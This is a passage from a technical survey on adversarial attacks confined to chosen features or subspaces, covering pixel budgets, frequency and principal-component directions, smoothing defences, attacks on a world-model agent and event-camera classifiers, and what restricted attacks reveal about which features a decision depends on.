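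Anyone applying the limit needs to check whether k counts pixels or single colour values. Zhong and Liu count pixels, while Imtiaz et al. and Cinà et al. count colour values. Twenty pixels contain 60 colour values, but a limit on 20-pixel attacks covers a fixed set of 60 values only if those values belong to at most 20 pixels.

### Blocks of features

An attacker can usually change a whole block of coordinates, such as one sensor's readings or one company's columns, so the attack's result depends on how much that block happens to affect the model's output.

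Zhong and Liu tested blocks with a separate ε by confining changes to a single shape, which the attack could place anywhere in the image. An ordinary network had 83.0% accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. With a circle of 208 pixels, the combined attack reduced this to 44.2% at ε = 8/255 and to 8.8% at 64/255. With a letter "A" of 1,747 pixels, it reduced accuracy to 2.0% at 8/255. The letter has about eight times as many pixels as the circle, so the letter at 8/255 allows about the same total change as the circle at 64/255. The attack did somewhat better with the letter, though the two shapes also differ in outline and in the area they span.

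Vulnerability is harder to compare when a model combines different kinds of data (modalities), because their attack budgets have different units. Suppose a linear model takes a small colour image of 3,072 values, each with a weight of 0.01, and a record of ten standardised columns, each with a weight of 0.5. An attack on the image with ε = 8/255 can shift the score by 0.96. An attack on the record can shift it by 0.5 if each column may change by 0.1 standard deviations, and by 1.0 if the limit is 0.2. The choice of budget therefore determines which modality appears more vulnerable.

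In vertical federated learning, several organisations hold different features of the same people or objects. Each organisation converts its features into an embedding, a list of numbers, and sends it to a central model. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning*, simulated an attacker who intercepts some of these embeddings and changes them within a fixed limit. They used six datasets of tables, images and text, and in most cases divided the features equally between the parties.

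On every dataset, the attack succeeded significantly more often with the best set of parties than with other sets. In one test, seven parties each held a strip of the same clothing image, and the attacker could corrupt any two. A search that used results from earlier rounds first selected a less effective pair, but eventually settled on parties 1 and 7 out of the 21 possible pairs. Choosing a new random set in every round gave a steady but lower success rate.

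These differences are between sets of embeddings, not sets of input features. An attacker who changes an embedding directly can give it values that no allowed change to the party's features would produce. An attack restricted to those features could therefore succeed less often, and the ranking of the parties might change.

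## Subspaces that mix coordinates: frequencies, principal components and gradient directions

The attacks described so far perturb only chosen coordinates, such as pixels, columns or sensor readings. An attacker can also perturb an input along chosen patterns that each involve many coordinates, such as a gradual change in brightness across a photograph. The allowed perturbations then lie in a subspace whose directions mix coordinates.

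### From coordinates to directions

To describe a perturbation by its patterns, take d directions v₁, …, v_d, each of length 1 and at right angles to all the others. Every perturbation is a weighted sum of them:

δ = a₁v₁ + … + a_d v_d

The attacker chooses k of the directions and keeps the coefficients of the others at zero. If the directions are the coordinate axes, this is the familiar attack on a free set S. Otherwise, a free subspace V replaces S.

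Frequencies are one such choice. In a row of four pixels, the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) brightens every pixel equally and has the lowest frequency, while (1, −1, 1, −1) alternates from pixel to pixel and has a high one. Another choice is principal components, which depend on the data. The first is the direction along which the training inputs vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.

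An attack along a single mixed direction can be very effective or useless. The credit model has weights 2, −1, 0.5 and 0, and the applicant's score is 0.9. Moving by t along (−1, 1, −1, 0) lowers the score by 3.5t, so the decision flips at a budget of 0.257, the same budget as when all four coordinates are free. Moving by t along (1, 2, 0, 0) leaves the score unchanged, because the first coordinate raises it by 2t and the second lowers it by 2t, so no budget flips the decision.

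Freeing k directions can also allow a larger perturbation than freeing k coordinates at the same ε. With ε = 0.1, freeing one coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image allows a perturbation with an l2 length of 0.1, while freeing one direction that changes all 3,072 values equally allows a length of 5.5. A comparison between k pixels and k frequencies at the same ε therefore favours the frequencies.

### Why projection needs care

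For a free set of coordinates, clipping each coordinate separately gives the nearest allowed perturbation. This fails for directions that mix coordinates, because the budget limits the entries of δ and each entry depends on the coefficients of several directions.

Suppose three coordinates may change only if their changes add up to zero. The budget is ε = 0.10, and a step has produced the changes (0.12, −0.04, −0.08).

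| Method | Result | Sum is zero? | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| clip each entry | (0.10, −0.04, −0.08) | no | yes |
| clip, then subtract the mean | (0.107, −0.033, −0.073) | yes | no |
| shrink the whole vector | (0.10, −0.033, −0.067) | yes | yes |
| find the nearest allowed point | (0.10, −0.03, −0.07) | yes | yes |

Shrinking δ always gives an allowed perturbation, but it can leave most of the budget unused. If one pixel is already at its maximum and δ would raise it further, the only valid scale factor is zero. Finding the nearest allowed perturbation requires solving a quadratic program, which minimises squared distance under linear constraints. *CIVA* uses less computation by clipping the perturbation and projecting it back onto the subspace after each update, which leaves an error below 0.001 on the pixel scale.

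Taking the sign of each slope is right when each coordinate has its own limit, but not when the slopes belong to mixed directions, because the same subspace has many possible bases and taking signs gives a different step for each. *CIVA* instead divides all the coefficients' slopes by a single number, their typical size, which preserves the gradient's direction within the subspace.

These difficulties disappear if the perturbation has an l2 limit and there is no data range to enforce. The attacker can then find the nearest allowed point by projecting δ onto the subspace and, if the result is too long, scaling it down to the limit.

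### How much of the gradient lies in the subspace

Dohmatob and colleagues study l2-limited attacks on two-class models with a score f. They define the fooling rate of a subspace V as the share of positively classified inputs for which some perturbation in V, of length at most ε, makes the prediction negative. The definition assumes that the attack finds such a perturbation whenever one exists, and it ignores the true labels.

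Their central condition, viability, concerns how closely the gradient's direction aligns with the subspace V. If the gradient at an input is scaled to length 1 and projected onto V, the projection has length 1 when the gradient lies entirely inside V and 0 when it is at right angles to V. V is viable at level α if this length is at least α for all but a small share u of the inputs.

A large α helps only if the gradient doesn't change too quickly as the attacker moves. Suppose the gradient's length is at least β for all but a share g of the inputs, and the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then, for budgets up to αβ/L,

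fooling rate ≥ share of inputs with m(x) ≤ αε/2, minus u, minus g

where m(x) is the l2 margin that a linear approximation predicts, the score divided by the length of its gradient.

In the proof, the attacker moves in a straight line for a distance ε within V, in the direction that lowers the score fastest at x. If the score were linear, it would fall by at least α times the gradient's length times ε. Curvature can reduce this fall by at most Lε²/2, which is no more than half of it for budgets up to αβ/L. At least half the fall therefore remains, which explains the factor of ½. For example, with a score of 0.9, a gradient of length 1, α = 0.5 and L = 0.1, the theorem guarantees a flip at a budget of 3.6, compared with 1.8 for a linear score.

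If the gradient hardly changes near the input, the proof gives a factor close to α instead of α/2. The theorem as printed omits α from this factor, which would mean that restricting the attack to V barely weakens it and would contradict the paper's upper bound. That bound applies to convex scores, which curve only upwards, and limits the fooling rate to the share of inputs with m(x) ≤ αε if the projected length never exceeds α. For a linear score, the two bounds are equal, so the result is exact.

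### Random directions and leading gradient directions

A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input contains about √(k/d) of the gradient's length, the ratio behind Fawzi and colleagues' distance rule. Dohmatob and colleagues bound the probability that the fraction falls short of this by more than t at 2e^(−t²d/2). For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, a random subspace with 1% as many dimensions contains at least 0.09 of the gradient's length with about 99.9% probability. For a table with 48 columns and five random directions, the expected fraction is 0.32, but the bound guarantees only that it is at least 0.02 with 77% probability. The bound is therefore informative for photographs but of little use for small tables, as is the random-set law for individual coordinates.

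An attacker who knows the model can do much better than with random directions by choosing directions in which the model's gradients often point. The attacker collects the gradient directions at many inputs and finds the k-dimensional subspace that contains the largest average share, s, of their squared length. The theorem states that this subspace is viable at any level α below √s for all but at most a fraction (1 − s)/(1 − α²) of the inputs.

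With s = 0.9 and α = 0.5, at least 87% of inputs have half or more of their gradient's length in the subspace. An input that falls short has less than a quarter of its squared gradient length there, and every other input has at most all of it, so the average could not reach 0.9 if more than 13% of inputs fell short. A random subspace would need a quarter of all dimensions to reach the same α, whereas a few leading directions may be enough.

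Dohmatob and colleagues computed the leading direction from 1,000 gradients and added it to separate test inputs. This fixed vector is a universal adversarial perturbation, because the attacker doesn't adapt it to each input. The experiments used two networks with random inner weights and one trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from eights. In every case one direction dominated the others, and the fooling rate rose quickly with the budget.

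The calculation first subtracts the average gradient, which can remove the most useful direction. In a linear model, all gradients are identical, so the subtraction would leave only zeros.

### Low frequencies

Interest in frequency subspaces began with black-box attacks. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, keeping only the lowest 28 by 28 frequencies in each colour channel reduces the queries per gradient estimate from 150,529 to 2,353. Dohmatob and colleagues cite low-frequency attacks from 2018 and 2019 as evidence that small subspaces can suffice, and their theory gives a condition for when such a subspace is effective. The 28 by 28 frequencies make up 1/64 of the dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would contain about an eighth of the gradient's length. Under an l2 limit, the low frequencies are a better choice than a random subspace if they contain a larger share of that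 length.

*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) describes a 2018 defence that kept only the k largest frequency components of an image. Other researchers broke it in 2020 with attacks tailored to it, which led Pfrommer and colleagues to look for a projection defence with a proof of robustness.

### Attacks on low-variance components

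Pfrommer and colleagues first tested whether image classifiers are vulnerable in directions along which natural images hardly vary. On CIFAR-10, 620 principal components account for 99% of the variance, and the attack could use only the other 2,452. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it could use only the components outside those that account for 95% of the variance.

With an l-infinity budget roughly four times as large, the attack succeeded about as often as an ordinary projected gradient attack. It did far better than random noise of the same size. At a budget of 32/255, people could still easily recognise the attacked CIFAR-10 images, and the perturbations were less visible than the ordinary attack's.

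The low-variance directions make up 80% of the dimensions. A random subspace that large would contain about 89% of the gradient's length, so an attack restricted to it would need only 12% more l2 budget. Although the measured fourfold increase is in l-infinity budget, it suggests that the low-variance directions are much less useful to an attacker than random ones. The true difference may be smaller, because Pfrommer and colleagues had to solve a quadratic program at every step, which limited them to five steps, compared with 40 for the ordinary attack.

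A direction can also have low variance and still be important. If one record in a thousand has a fraud flag, the flag's variance is only about 0.001, but the flag could determine the outcome for every record that has it. For CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the defended classifier is better evidence that the low-variance directions contribute little.

### Removing the directions

The defence builds on randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most probable class. If one class wins clearly enough, there is a certificate for all perturbations up to some l2 length R. Projected smoothing adds a step at each end:

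1. Project the input onto its first p principal components, 450 for CIFAR-10 and 150 for SVHN.
2. Add random noise to these p numbers many times.
3. Turn each noisy version back into an image, classify it and combine the results.

A perturbation δ now affects the prediction only through its projection onto the p components. The certificate therefore covers every δ whose projection has length at most R, and only the valid pixel range limits the rest of δ. The low-variance attack on CIFAR-10 uses only directions beyond the 620th component, so it cannot change the output of a model that keeps the first 450 components.

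The defence reduced accuracy without an attack from 87.8% to 85.8% on CIFAR-10. In a separate test on 500 images, Pfrommer and colleagues also let the attacker add a limited amount of the high-variance components. The table shows accuracy under attack:

| ε | Low-variance only: ordinary smoothing | Low-variance only: projected smoothing | High-variance part up to length 1: ordinary smoothing | High-variance part up to length 1: projected smoothing |
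|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 76% | 79% | 34% | 35% |
| 16/255 | 71% | 79% | 28% | 35% |
| 32/255 | 59% | 79% | 20% | 35% |

As proved, the defence's accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the low-variance part. But at 8/255, even a small high-variance part reduces both models' accuracy to about 35%. Projection removes the low-variance directions but barely reduces the model's vulnerability in the others.

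Pfrommer and colleagues emphasise that the volume of their certified region on CIFAR-10 was 706 orders of magnitude larger than that of the best alternative. Spread over 3,072 dimensions, this is a factor of only about 1.7 per dimension. The gain comes from the directions the model discards. In the directions it keeps, the certified radius was about the same as with ordinary smoothing.

### Directions from an agent's own attack gradients

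*CIVA* takes its directions from the model it attacks, DreamerV3. This agent learns an internal model of its environment and acts on images of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 values. *CIVA* first runs a projected gradient attack on 600 frames against the agent's critic, which predicts future reward, and extracts the 32 directions that best summarise the resulting perturbations. During the real attack, it adjusts only 32 coefficients per frame and smooths them over time so that the perturbation doesn't flicker.

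With ε = 24/255, the attack reduced the agent's reward on a simulated walking task from 952 to 704. Variants of the attack show how much the choice of directions matters:

| Free directions | Smoothed over time? | Drop in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 32 from the critic's gradients | yes | 26.07% |
| 32 from the critic's gradients | no | 26.84% |
| 32 random | yes | 6.90% |
| 32 from gradients of the predicted immediate reward | yes | 4.84% |
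| all 12,288 pixel values | no | 12.61% |

The weak result for random directions fits the viability theory. A random subspace of this size contains only about 5% of the gradient's length.

The last row is more surprising, because an attacker who controls every pixel could have used any of the subspace perturbations. One possible reason is that the attack lowers the critic's prediction for the current frame, while the table measures the reward the agent finally earns, and a perturbation can do better on the first measure but worse on the second. *CIVA* attributes the result to the agent's memory, which dilutes changes that differ from frame to frame. Consistent with this, without smoothing, the subspace perturbations varied only about half as much between frames as the full-pixel ones. The comparison therefore shows that the 32 directions made this search more effective, not that they contain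 the strongest attack.

In the video game Pong, the agent's score fell from 21 to 3. The paper reports this as an 86% drop, but Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so the agent still won on average. The results for each task are averages over five episodes.

### Are perturbations low-rank?

*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) argues that adversarial perturbations in general occupy few dimensions. A classifier with C classes computes C scores, each with its own gradient with respect to the input. The gradient of any loss computed from the scores is a weighted sum of these gradients, so it lies in a subspace with at most C dimensions. For ImageNet, that is at most 1,000 of the input's 150,528 dimensions.

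This is correct for each gradient, but it doesn't confine a whole attack to one small subspace, because the C gradients change from step to step and from image to image. Under an l-infinity limit, taking the sign of the gradient also moves the step out of the subspace. In the credit model, the gradient always lies along (2, −1, 0.5, 0), but the sign step goes along (1, −1, 1, 0).

Liu and colleagues measure a different kind of rank. They treat each colour channel of an image as a matrix and break it down into patterns, each the product of one column and one row. For 1,000 images, they rebuilt perturbations from the strongest 20% of these patterns. The median l2 length rose from 2.27 for the original attack to 2.44, so a fifth of the patterns was nearly enough to match it. For a channel of 224 by 224 pixels, however, a fifth is about 45 patterns, and choosing them still leaves about 36% of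 the original degrees of freedom. The patterns can also differ for every image, so this result doesn't identify a subspace that an attacker could fix in advance.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether perturbations for different models share a structure. They trained a compression network on gradients from one image classifier and used it to generate search directions for black-box attacks on others. The median perturbation size that HopSkipJump needed fell from 2.64 to 0.82 for a bird species classifier and from 1.63 to 1.07 for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet.

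Principal components of the same gradients gave no improvement over the ordinary attack, so the shared structure seems to be nonlinear, at least across different models and varied photographs. *CIVA* addressed an easier problem because it collected gradients from the target itself on frames from a single task.

### Directions that one model ignores

An attack confined to a subspace can fail against one model and be highly effective against another that receives the same data. *Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property* (Dipu, Miah and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with event cameras, which record when each small change in brightness occurs instead of taking whole pictures.

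They compared two models on simulated streams divided into 2-millisecond steps. One model adds up the activity in windows of ten steps and classifies the sums. The other is a spiking network, which processes the steps one by one. The attack allowed only perturbations whose entries add up to zero in every window, as in the three-coordinate example above. After each attack update, it projected the perturbation back onto this subspace.

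| Attack | ε | Spiking network's accuracy | Window model's accuracy | Window model's labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 96.90% | 97.80% | – |
| zero-sum | 0.10 | 50.73% | 97.80% | 0% |
| zero-sum | 0.25 | 0.33% | 97.80% | 0% |
| zero-sum | 0.50 | 0.00% | 97.80% | 0% |
| unrestricted | 0.10 | 5.43% | 95.80% | 2.1% |
| unrestricted | 0.25 | 0.00% | 90.97% | 7.0% |

Across seven versions of the zero-sum attack and 21,000 attacked streams, the window model's labels never changed. This follows from the attack's design, which keeps the sums the same, so the model receives the same input apart from rounding errors. Its gradient is orthogonal to the subspace at every possible input. This matters because orthogonality at one input would rule out only a linear effect nearby. The unchanged labels confirm that the projection worked, and the empirical finding is the spiking network's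 collapse.

Restricting the attack to the zero-sum subspace weakened it at ε = 0.10, even though that subspace has nine tenths of the dimensions. The spiking network kept 50.73% accuracy, compared with 5.43% under the unrestricted attack. As with the low-variance components, the few excluded dimensions were unusually useful to the attack.

Dipu and colleagues found the same effect in recorded gestures. Their attacker could only move existing events to other times within their original window. Moving up to 10% of events made a convolutional spiking network misclassify 81.56% of the recordings it had classified correctly. Random moves over similar distances caused misclassification in 0.56%.

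A perturbation that leaves one set of window sums unchanged usually alters the sums for windows that start at other times. Requiring the attack to preserve a second and then a third set of sums reduced the free subspace from 87.5% of the dimensions to 75% and then 62.5%. The attack's success rate against one trained spiking network fell from 74.9% to 61.9% and then 37.2%. A recurrent network remained almost completely vulnerable under all three restrictions.

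## What success and failure say about the coordinates a decision depends on

A restricted attack either changes a prediction or fails to. Auditors usually want to know something broader, such as whether a credit model relies on income. Several common arguments for answering that from an attack result are invalid, and "relies on" has more than one meaning.

### Dependence, importance, information and causation

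Restricted attacks test local dependence: whether changing the free set S alone, within the stated budget, can change the prediction on a given input.

An attribution method divides the difference between a model's output on one input and a reference output among the input's coordinates. SHAP, a widely used method, usually takes the model's average output as the reference. For a linear model with statistically independent coordinates, each coordinate's share is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. An applicant with exactly average income therefore gets an attribution of zero for income, even if income has the largest weight and a small change in it would flip the decision. The zero is correct because income does not explain why this applicant's score differs from the average, but it is not evidence about what a change in income would do.

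In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result that covers SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the model's slopes along a path from a reference input. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, these attributions alone don't guarantee better than a guess at whether the output rises or falls with a feature near the input, or whether it responds at all. The attributions depend partly on the model's behaviour at distant reference inputs, so two models can have identical attributions and respond in opposite ways to a small change. Bilodeau and colleagues found that simply evaluating the model many times can work better. A restricted attack also evaluates the model repeatedly, using gradients to choose each new input.

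A column can also carry information that the model ignores. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example in which the model's output is x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁. Anyone who knows x₂ can predict the output perfectly, yet changing x₂ has no effect, so an attack on x₂ fails at every budget. A second model that returns x₂ would give the same output on every real record, but an attack on x₂ would succeed. No amount of real data can distinguish the two models, but the attack can because it creates records in which x₁ and x₂ differ.

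An attack result shows how a model responds to changes in its inputs, not cause and effect in the world. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's real attributes from the numbers given to the algorithm, and an attack changes only the numbers. If raising the recorded income by €2,000 turns a refusal into an approval, the recorded income affects the model's output. A real pay rise might also change the applicant's savings and debts, which are other inputs to the model, so the combined effect could be different. Nor does the attack show whether income affects repayment.

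### What a successful attack establishes

Suppose an attack restricted to S flips a prediction. The original and perturbed inputs agree on every coordinate outside S, so if the model always gives the same output for the same input, the change in S must have caused the flip. This conclusion holds regardless of how good the search was.

Its premises can still fail in practice. A careless implementation may leave noise outside S. A model with a random component, such as one that classifies noisy copies of its input, may give different answers for the same input. An auditor can check for both problems by comparing the original and attacked inputs coordinate by coordinate and running each through the model several times.

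The conclusion also holds only near one input. In the credit model, an attack on S = {1, 3} flips the decision for the applicant with a score of 0.9 at a budget of 0.36, but an applicant with a score of 5 requires a budget of 2. The conclusion is also limited to the most harmful change within the budget, and random noise of the same size usually has a far smaller effect.

Success also applies to S as a whole, not to each coordinate in it. With S = {1, 4}, the attack flips the applicant's decision at a budget of 0.45 even though x₄ has zero weight. If an auditor frees 50 columns and the decision flips, it may depend on only one of them. The auditor can narrow S by removing columns as long as the attack still succeeds. With S = {1, 3} and ε = 0.4, neither column can be removed, because x₁ alone lowers the score by only 0.8, but at ε = 0.5, x₁ is enough.

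### What a failed attack leaves open

A failed attack doesn't show that the decision is independent of S. The search may have been weak, but the conclusion wouldn't follow even if the attack were perfect.

Take the score max(x₁, x₂) − 0.5 at the input (1, 1), where it equals 0.5. If x₁ falls, the maximum is still 1 because of x₂, so the score stays at 0.5 however far x₁ moves. The same goes for x₂. If both fall by more than 0.5, the score becomes negative and the prediction flips. The model has no other inputs, so the decision must depend on these two, yet each passes for irrelevant when the attacker frees it alone. Replacing the maximum with the minimum gives the opposite pattern:

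| Score at (1, 1) | Smallest flip, x₁ free | Smallest flip, x₂ free | Smallest flip, both free |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(x₁, x₂) − 0.5 | none | none | 0.5 |
| min(x₁, x₂) − 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neither row obeys the reciprocal rule that links the margins of a linear score. The first row is more worrying for an auditor. A dataset might contain both a person's age and the year of their first job, and a model might respond to whichever is higher after scaling. An attack that frees one column at a time would then find nothing.

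Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, borrow two terms from the theory of causation. A value is a but-for cause of an output if changing it alone would change the output. It is an actual cause if changing it would change the output once certain other inputs had also changed. In their example, each coordinate is 0 or 1, and a model answers "yes" if 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5. When all three are 1, the sum is 0.6. Setting x₁ to 0 changes the answer, so x₁ = 1 is a but-for cause. Setting x₂ to 0 lowers the sum to 0.5, which is still a "yes", but the answer would change if x₃ were already 0. So x₂ = 1 is only an actual cause. An attack restricted to one coordinate detects but-for causes but misses values that are only actual causes.

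An auditor can look for these hidden dependences by attacking S together with another set T. If no change to T alone flips the prediction but some change to S and T together does, then S matters once T has changed. This conclusion requires proof that changing T alone cannot flip the prediction, since a failed search might have missed a flip.

If a perfect attack fails, the prediction stays the same for every change to S within ε, as long as all other coordinates keep their current values.

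### Lower success rates and weaker reliance

If an attack on the same columns succeeds less often against one model than against another, the first model may still rely on those columns just as much.

Two linear models might both have absolute weights on S that add up to 2.5 and give an applicant scores of 0.9 and 1.8. Their predictions flip at budgets of 0.36 and 0.72. At ε = 0.5, the attack succeeds against the first and fails against the second, and if all applicants were like this one, the success rates would be 100% and 0%. But the same budget can shift both scores by the same amount. The models differ only in how far the applicant is from the boundary, perhaps because of a different constant. A third model with twice the weight on S and a score of 3.6 would also flip at 0.72, so it is more sensitive to S than the first model but harder to flip.

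Comparing shifts in score instead of flips doesn't solve the problem, because the scale of a score is arbitrary. Multiplying a model's score by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but makes every shift ten times as large. A better comparison uses the ratio of the restricted margin to the full attack's margin. If both original models have a total absolute weight of 3.5, their full margins are 0.257 and 0.514, and the ratio is 1.4 for each. For a linear model, this ratio is the total absolute weight divided by the absolute weight on S, so its inverse is the share of the model's sensitivity that S accounts for. For a neural network, the ratio is only an estimate, because either search may have missed a smaller change that flips the prediction.

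The same caution applies when one model scores two groups of people. The attack succeeds more often on a group with more borderline cases, even if the model responds to the columns in S the same way for both groups.

### A set against its complement

An attack can flip more predictions through S than through all the other coordinates just because S contains more coordinates, so this result doesn't by itself show that the decision depends mainly on S. In a linear model with 48 equal weights, any 40 coordinates have five times the total weight of the remaining eight, although no coordinate matters more than another.

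The comparison between S and its complement also depends on the units. In the credit model, the smallest perturbation that flips the applicant's decision is 0.36 through S = {1, 3} and 0.90 through {2, 4}. Suppose a developer records x₂ in a unit four times as large. Every value of x₂ is then a quarter of what it was, and changing its weight from −1 to −4 keeps all predictions the same. The smallest flip through {2, 4} is now 0.225, which is below the 0.36 for S, even though the model makes identical decisions.

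Changing either set alone may also be enough to flip the decision. At a budget of 1, changing {1, 3} or {2, 4} is enough, so success on S doesn't mean that keeping S fixed would protect the decision.

Mothilal and Tan ranked the features in real datasets, including income and credit data, with SHAP and with LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the outputs near an input. They then searched for changes that flipped the prediction, first allowing only a top-ranked feature to change and then allowing only the others to change. On two of the datasets, changing the features outside the top three produced more flips than changing any one of the top three. This may be partly because there were more of the other features to change. But that can't explain why, in hospital data with more than 200 features, changing LIME's third-ranked feature alone produced more flips than changing its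 top-ranked one.

### Smallest flips on a set and on its complement

Hsieh and colleagues turned the comparison into a pair of measures for judging explanations. Robustness-S is the restricted margin, which their experiments measure by l2 length. The other measure is the same quantity for the complement of S. They rest the method on two assumptions:

- If the important features stay fixed, changes to the other features have less influence on the prediction.
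- If only the important features may change, even a small change can easily flip the prediction.

A good explanation should therefore have a low Robustness-S and a high value on the complement. The maximum and minimum examples show that one assumption can hold without the other. In the maximum example with S = {1}, keeping x₁ fixed makes the prediction completely robust, as the first assumption requires, but changing x₁ alone never flips it. In the minimum example, changing x₁ flips the prediction easily, but so does changing x₂ while x₁ stays fixed. For a linear model, the two measures contain the same information once the full margin is known, so using both is useful mainly for models in which coordinates interact.

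Most explanations rank features instead of naming a set, so Hsieh and colleagues measured both quantities for the top 5% of features, the top 10% and so on up to 45%, and computed the area under each curve. This tests every ranking with sets of the same sizes, which removes one of the problems with comparing a set to its complement.

They also built rankings to optimise these measures. The plain greedy method starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the feature that improves the measure most on its own. Their preferred method, Greedy-AS, judges each feature in company. It samples 5,000 random subsets of the features not yet chosen, adds each subset to the current set, and uses a projected gradient attack to estimate the smallest flip. A linear regression then estimates how much each feature contributes on average. The method adds the top 5% and repeats the process. The areas below are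 averages over 100 images:

| Ranking | MNIST, set (lower is better) | MNIST, complement (higher is better) | ImageNet, set | ImageNet, complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 82.81 | 98.01 | 43.97 | 31.62 |
| one regression, no repetition | 83.59 | 86.37 | 47.07 | 24.54 |
| plain greedy | 171.56 | 83.57 | 58.45 | 21.16 |
| size of gradient | 91.72 | 88.00 | 45.53 | 27.13 |
| SHAP | 101.49 | 75.48 | 60.02 | 18.25 |
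| random order | 193.75 | 64.44 | 56.11 | 17.98 |

Plain greedy selection was only a little better than a random order at finding pixels that flip the prediction on MNIST, and slightly worse than random on ImageNet. A single regression on random subsets came close to the full method. Pixels that seem unimportant one at a time matter together, so the effect in the maximum example also occurs in image classifiers.

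Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that Greedy-AS ranks first on the same measure it optimises. This is a fair criticism of the comparison between methods, and Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge the advantage. But it doesn't affect what a single measurement means. If a small change confined to S flips the prediction, S matters locally, whichever method proposed it.

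### Deletion tests

Before these measures, researchers mostly tested explanations by removing features. A deletion test replaces the features that an explanation ranks highest and records how far the model's score falls. An insertion test keeps only those features and replaces the rest. Most models need a value for every coordinate, so the tester has to choose the replacement values.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, describe three common ways to replace a removed feature: with a fixed baseline value, by averaging over values drawn from the whole dataset, or by averaging over values that are plausible given the remaining features. The choice can decide the result. In the earlier example, the model returns x₁, x₂ is always a copy of x₁, and 0 and 1 are equally common. Removing x₁ from the input (1, 1) lowers the output from 1 to 0 with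 a baseline of 0, and to 0.5 with an average over the dataset. With the third method the output stays at 1, because x₁ can only be 1 when x₂ is 1, so the deletion appears to have no effect.

A fixed baseline can also hide important features. If the baseline is black, deleting a black pixel changes nothing, so the test can't detect that a model recognises a black dog by its colour. Hsieh and colleagues proved that a feature whose value equals the baseline contributes nothing to either test, however important it is. When they varied the tests' baseline, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, both computed with a baseline of zero, did much better in tests whose baseline was close to zero.

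An attack needs no reference value because it searches for the most harmful change around the actual input. It does need a budget, or a norm if it searches for the smallest change that flips the decision, and that choice can matter just as much as the choice of reference value. Tests based on attacks and tests based on reference values also sometimes disagree. With random replacement values, Greedy-AS had the best deletion result on MNIST, but on ImageNet SHAP scored better, at 143.27 to 219.52 (lower is better). Hsieh and colleagues suspect that SHAP had picked out pixels that are vulnerable to perturbation but have no meaning for people. Any method that uses attacks may also pick out such pixels, though they still matter if the goal is to find what the model depends on.

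### Sets that a verifier proves sufficient

An attack gives stronger evidence that a decision depends on S than that it doesn't depend on the coordinates outside S. If the search over those other coordinates misses a small perturbation that flips the decision, they look more robust than they are, and S looks closer to sufficient than it is. A verifier can rule this out by proving that no such perturbation exists.

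Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, use one to build a set A of features with a guarantee: as long as the features in A keep their values, no change of up to ε to the others can alter the prediction. A is then a sufficient set, and every restricted attack on its complement must fail at that budget. The procedure builds up the complement one feature at a time:

1. Start with no free features.
2. Take the next feature and let the verifier check whether any change to it and the features already free can flip the prediction.
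3. If none can, free the feature permanently.
4. If a flip exists, put the feature in A, keep it fixed from then on, and store the flipped input as an example.

If the verifier always reaches a correct answer, freeing any one member of A would make a flip possible, so A has no superfluous members. But A need not be the smallest such set or the only one. In the credit model, A depends on the order in which the procedure goes through the features. With a score of 0.9 and ε = 0.4, the free features are safe while their absolute weights add up to less than 2.25. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the procedure frees x₁, fixes x₂ and x₃, and frees x₄, which gives A = {2, 3}. In the order 2, 3, 4, 1, it frees the first three and fixes only x₁, which gives A = {1}. Both sets are sufficient and have no superfluous members, but they share no features.

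Wu and colleagues call the features outside A irrelevant. In the first of these results, x₁ would be called irrelevant even though it has the largest weight in the model. Under a more careful definition, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set without superfluous members. By that definition, x₁, x₂ and x₃ are relevant to this decision and x₄ is not. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) uses relevance to criticise the Shapley values that SHAP estimates, giving a small decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero.

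To keep A small, VeriX first frees the features that least affect the model's confidence. On MNIST, with a budget of ε = 5% of the pixel range, A averaged 181 of the 784 pixels, compared with 294 for a random order. The size of A also depends on the budget. For one handwritten 0, a budget of 1% left A empty, because no change of that size to any pixels could flip the prediction. An empty A shows only that the budget was too small to reveal a dependence.

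Later work has improved the ordering. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma and Urban, 2025) compared several orders on a small network for traffic signs. VeriX's order gave sets averaging 737 features, an order from *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) gave 357, and De Palma and Urban's gave 352.

Finding the smallest sufficient set is much harder than finding one with no unnecessary features. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) illustrates the difference for networks that add up a separate function of each feature. In such a network, each feature has its own worst-case effect on the score, and the smallest set consists of the features with the largest effects. In the credit model these effects are 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Fixing x₁ is sufficient because the other features can then lower the score of 0.9 by at most 0.6. When features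 interact, they no longer have separate effects that can be ranked this way. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues proved in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) that the problem is then as hard as for general networks, even if each interaction involves only a few features. Under standard assumptions, the number of verifier queries grows exponentially in the worst case.

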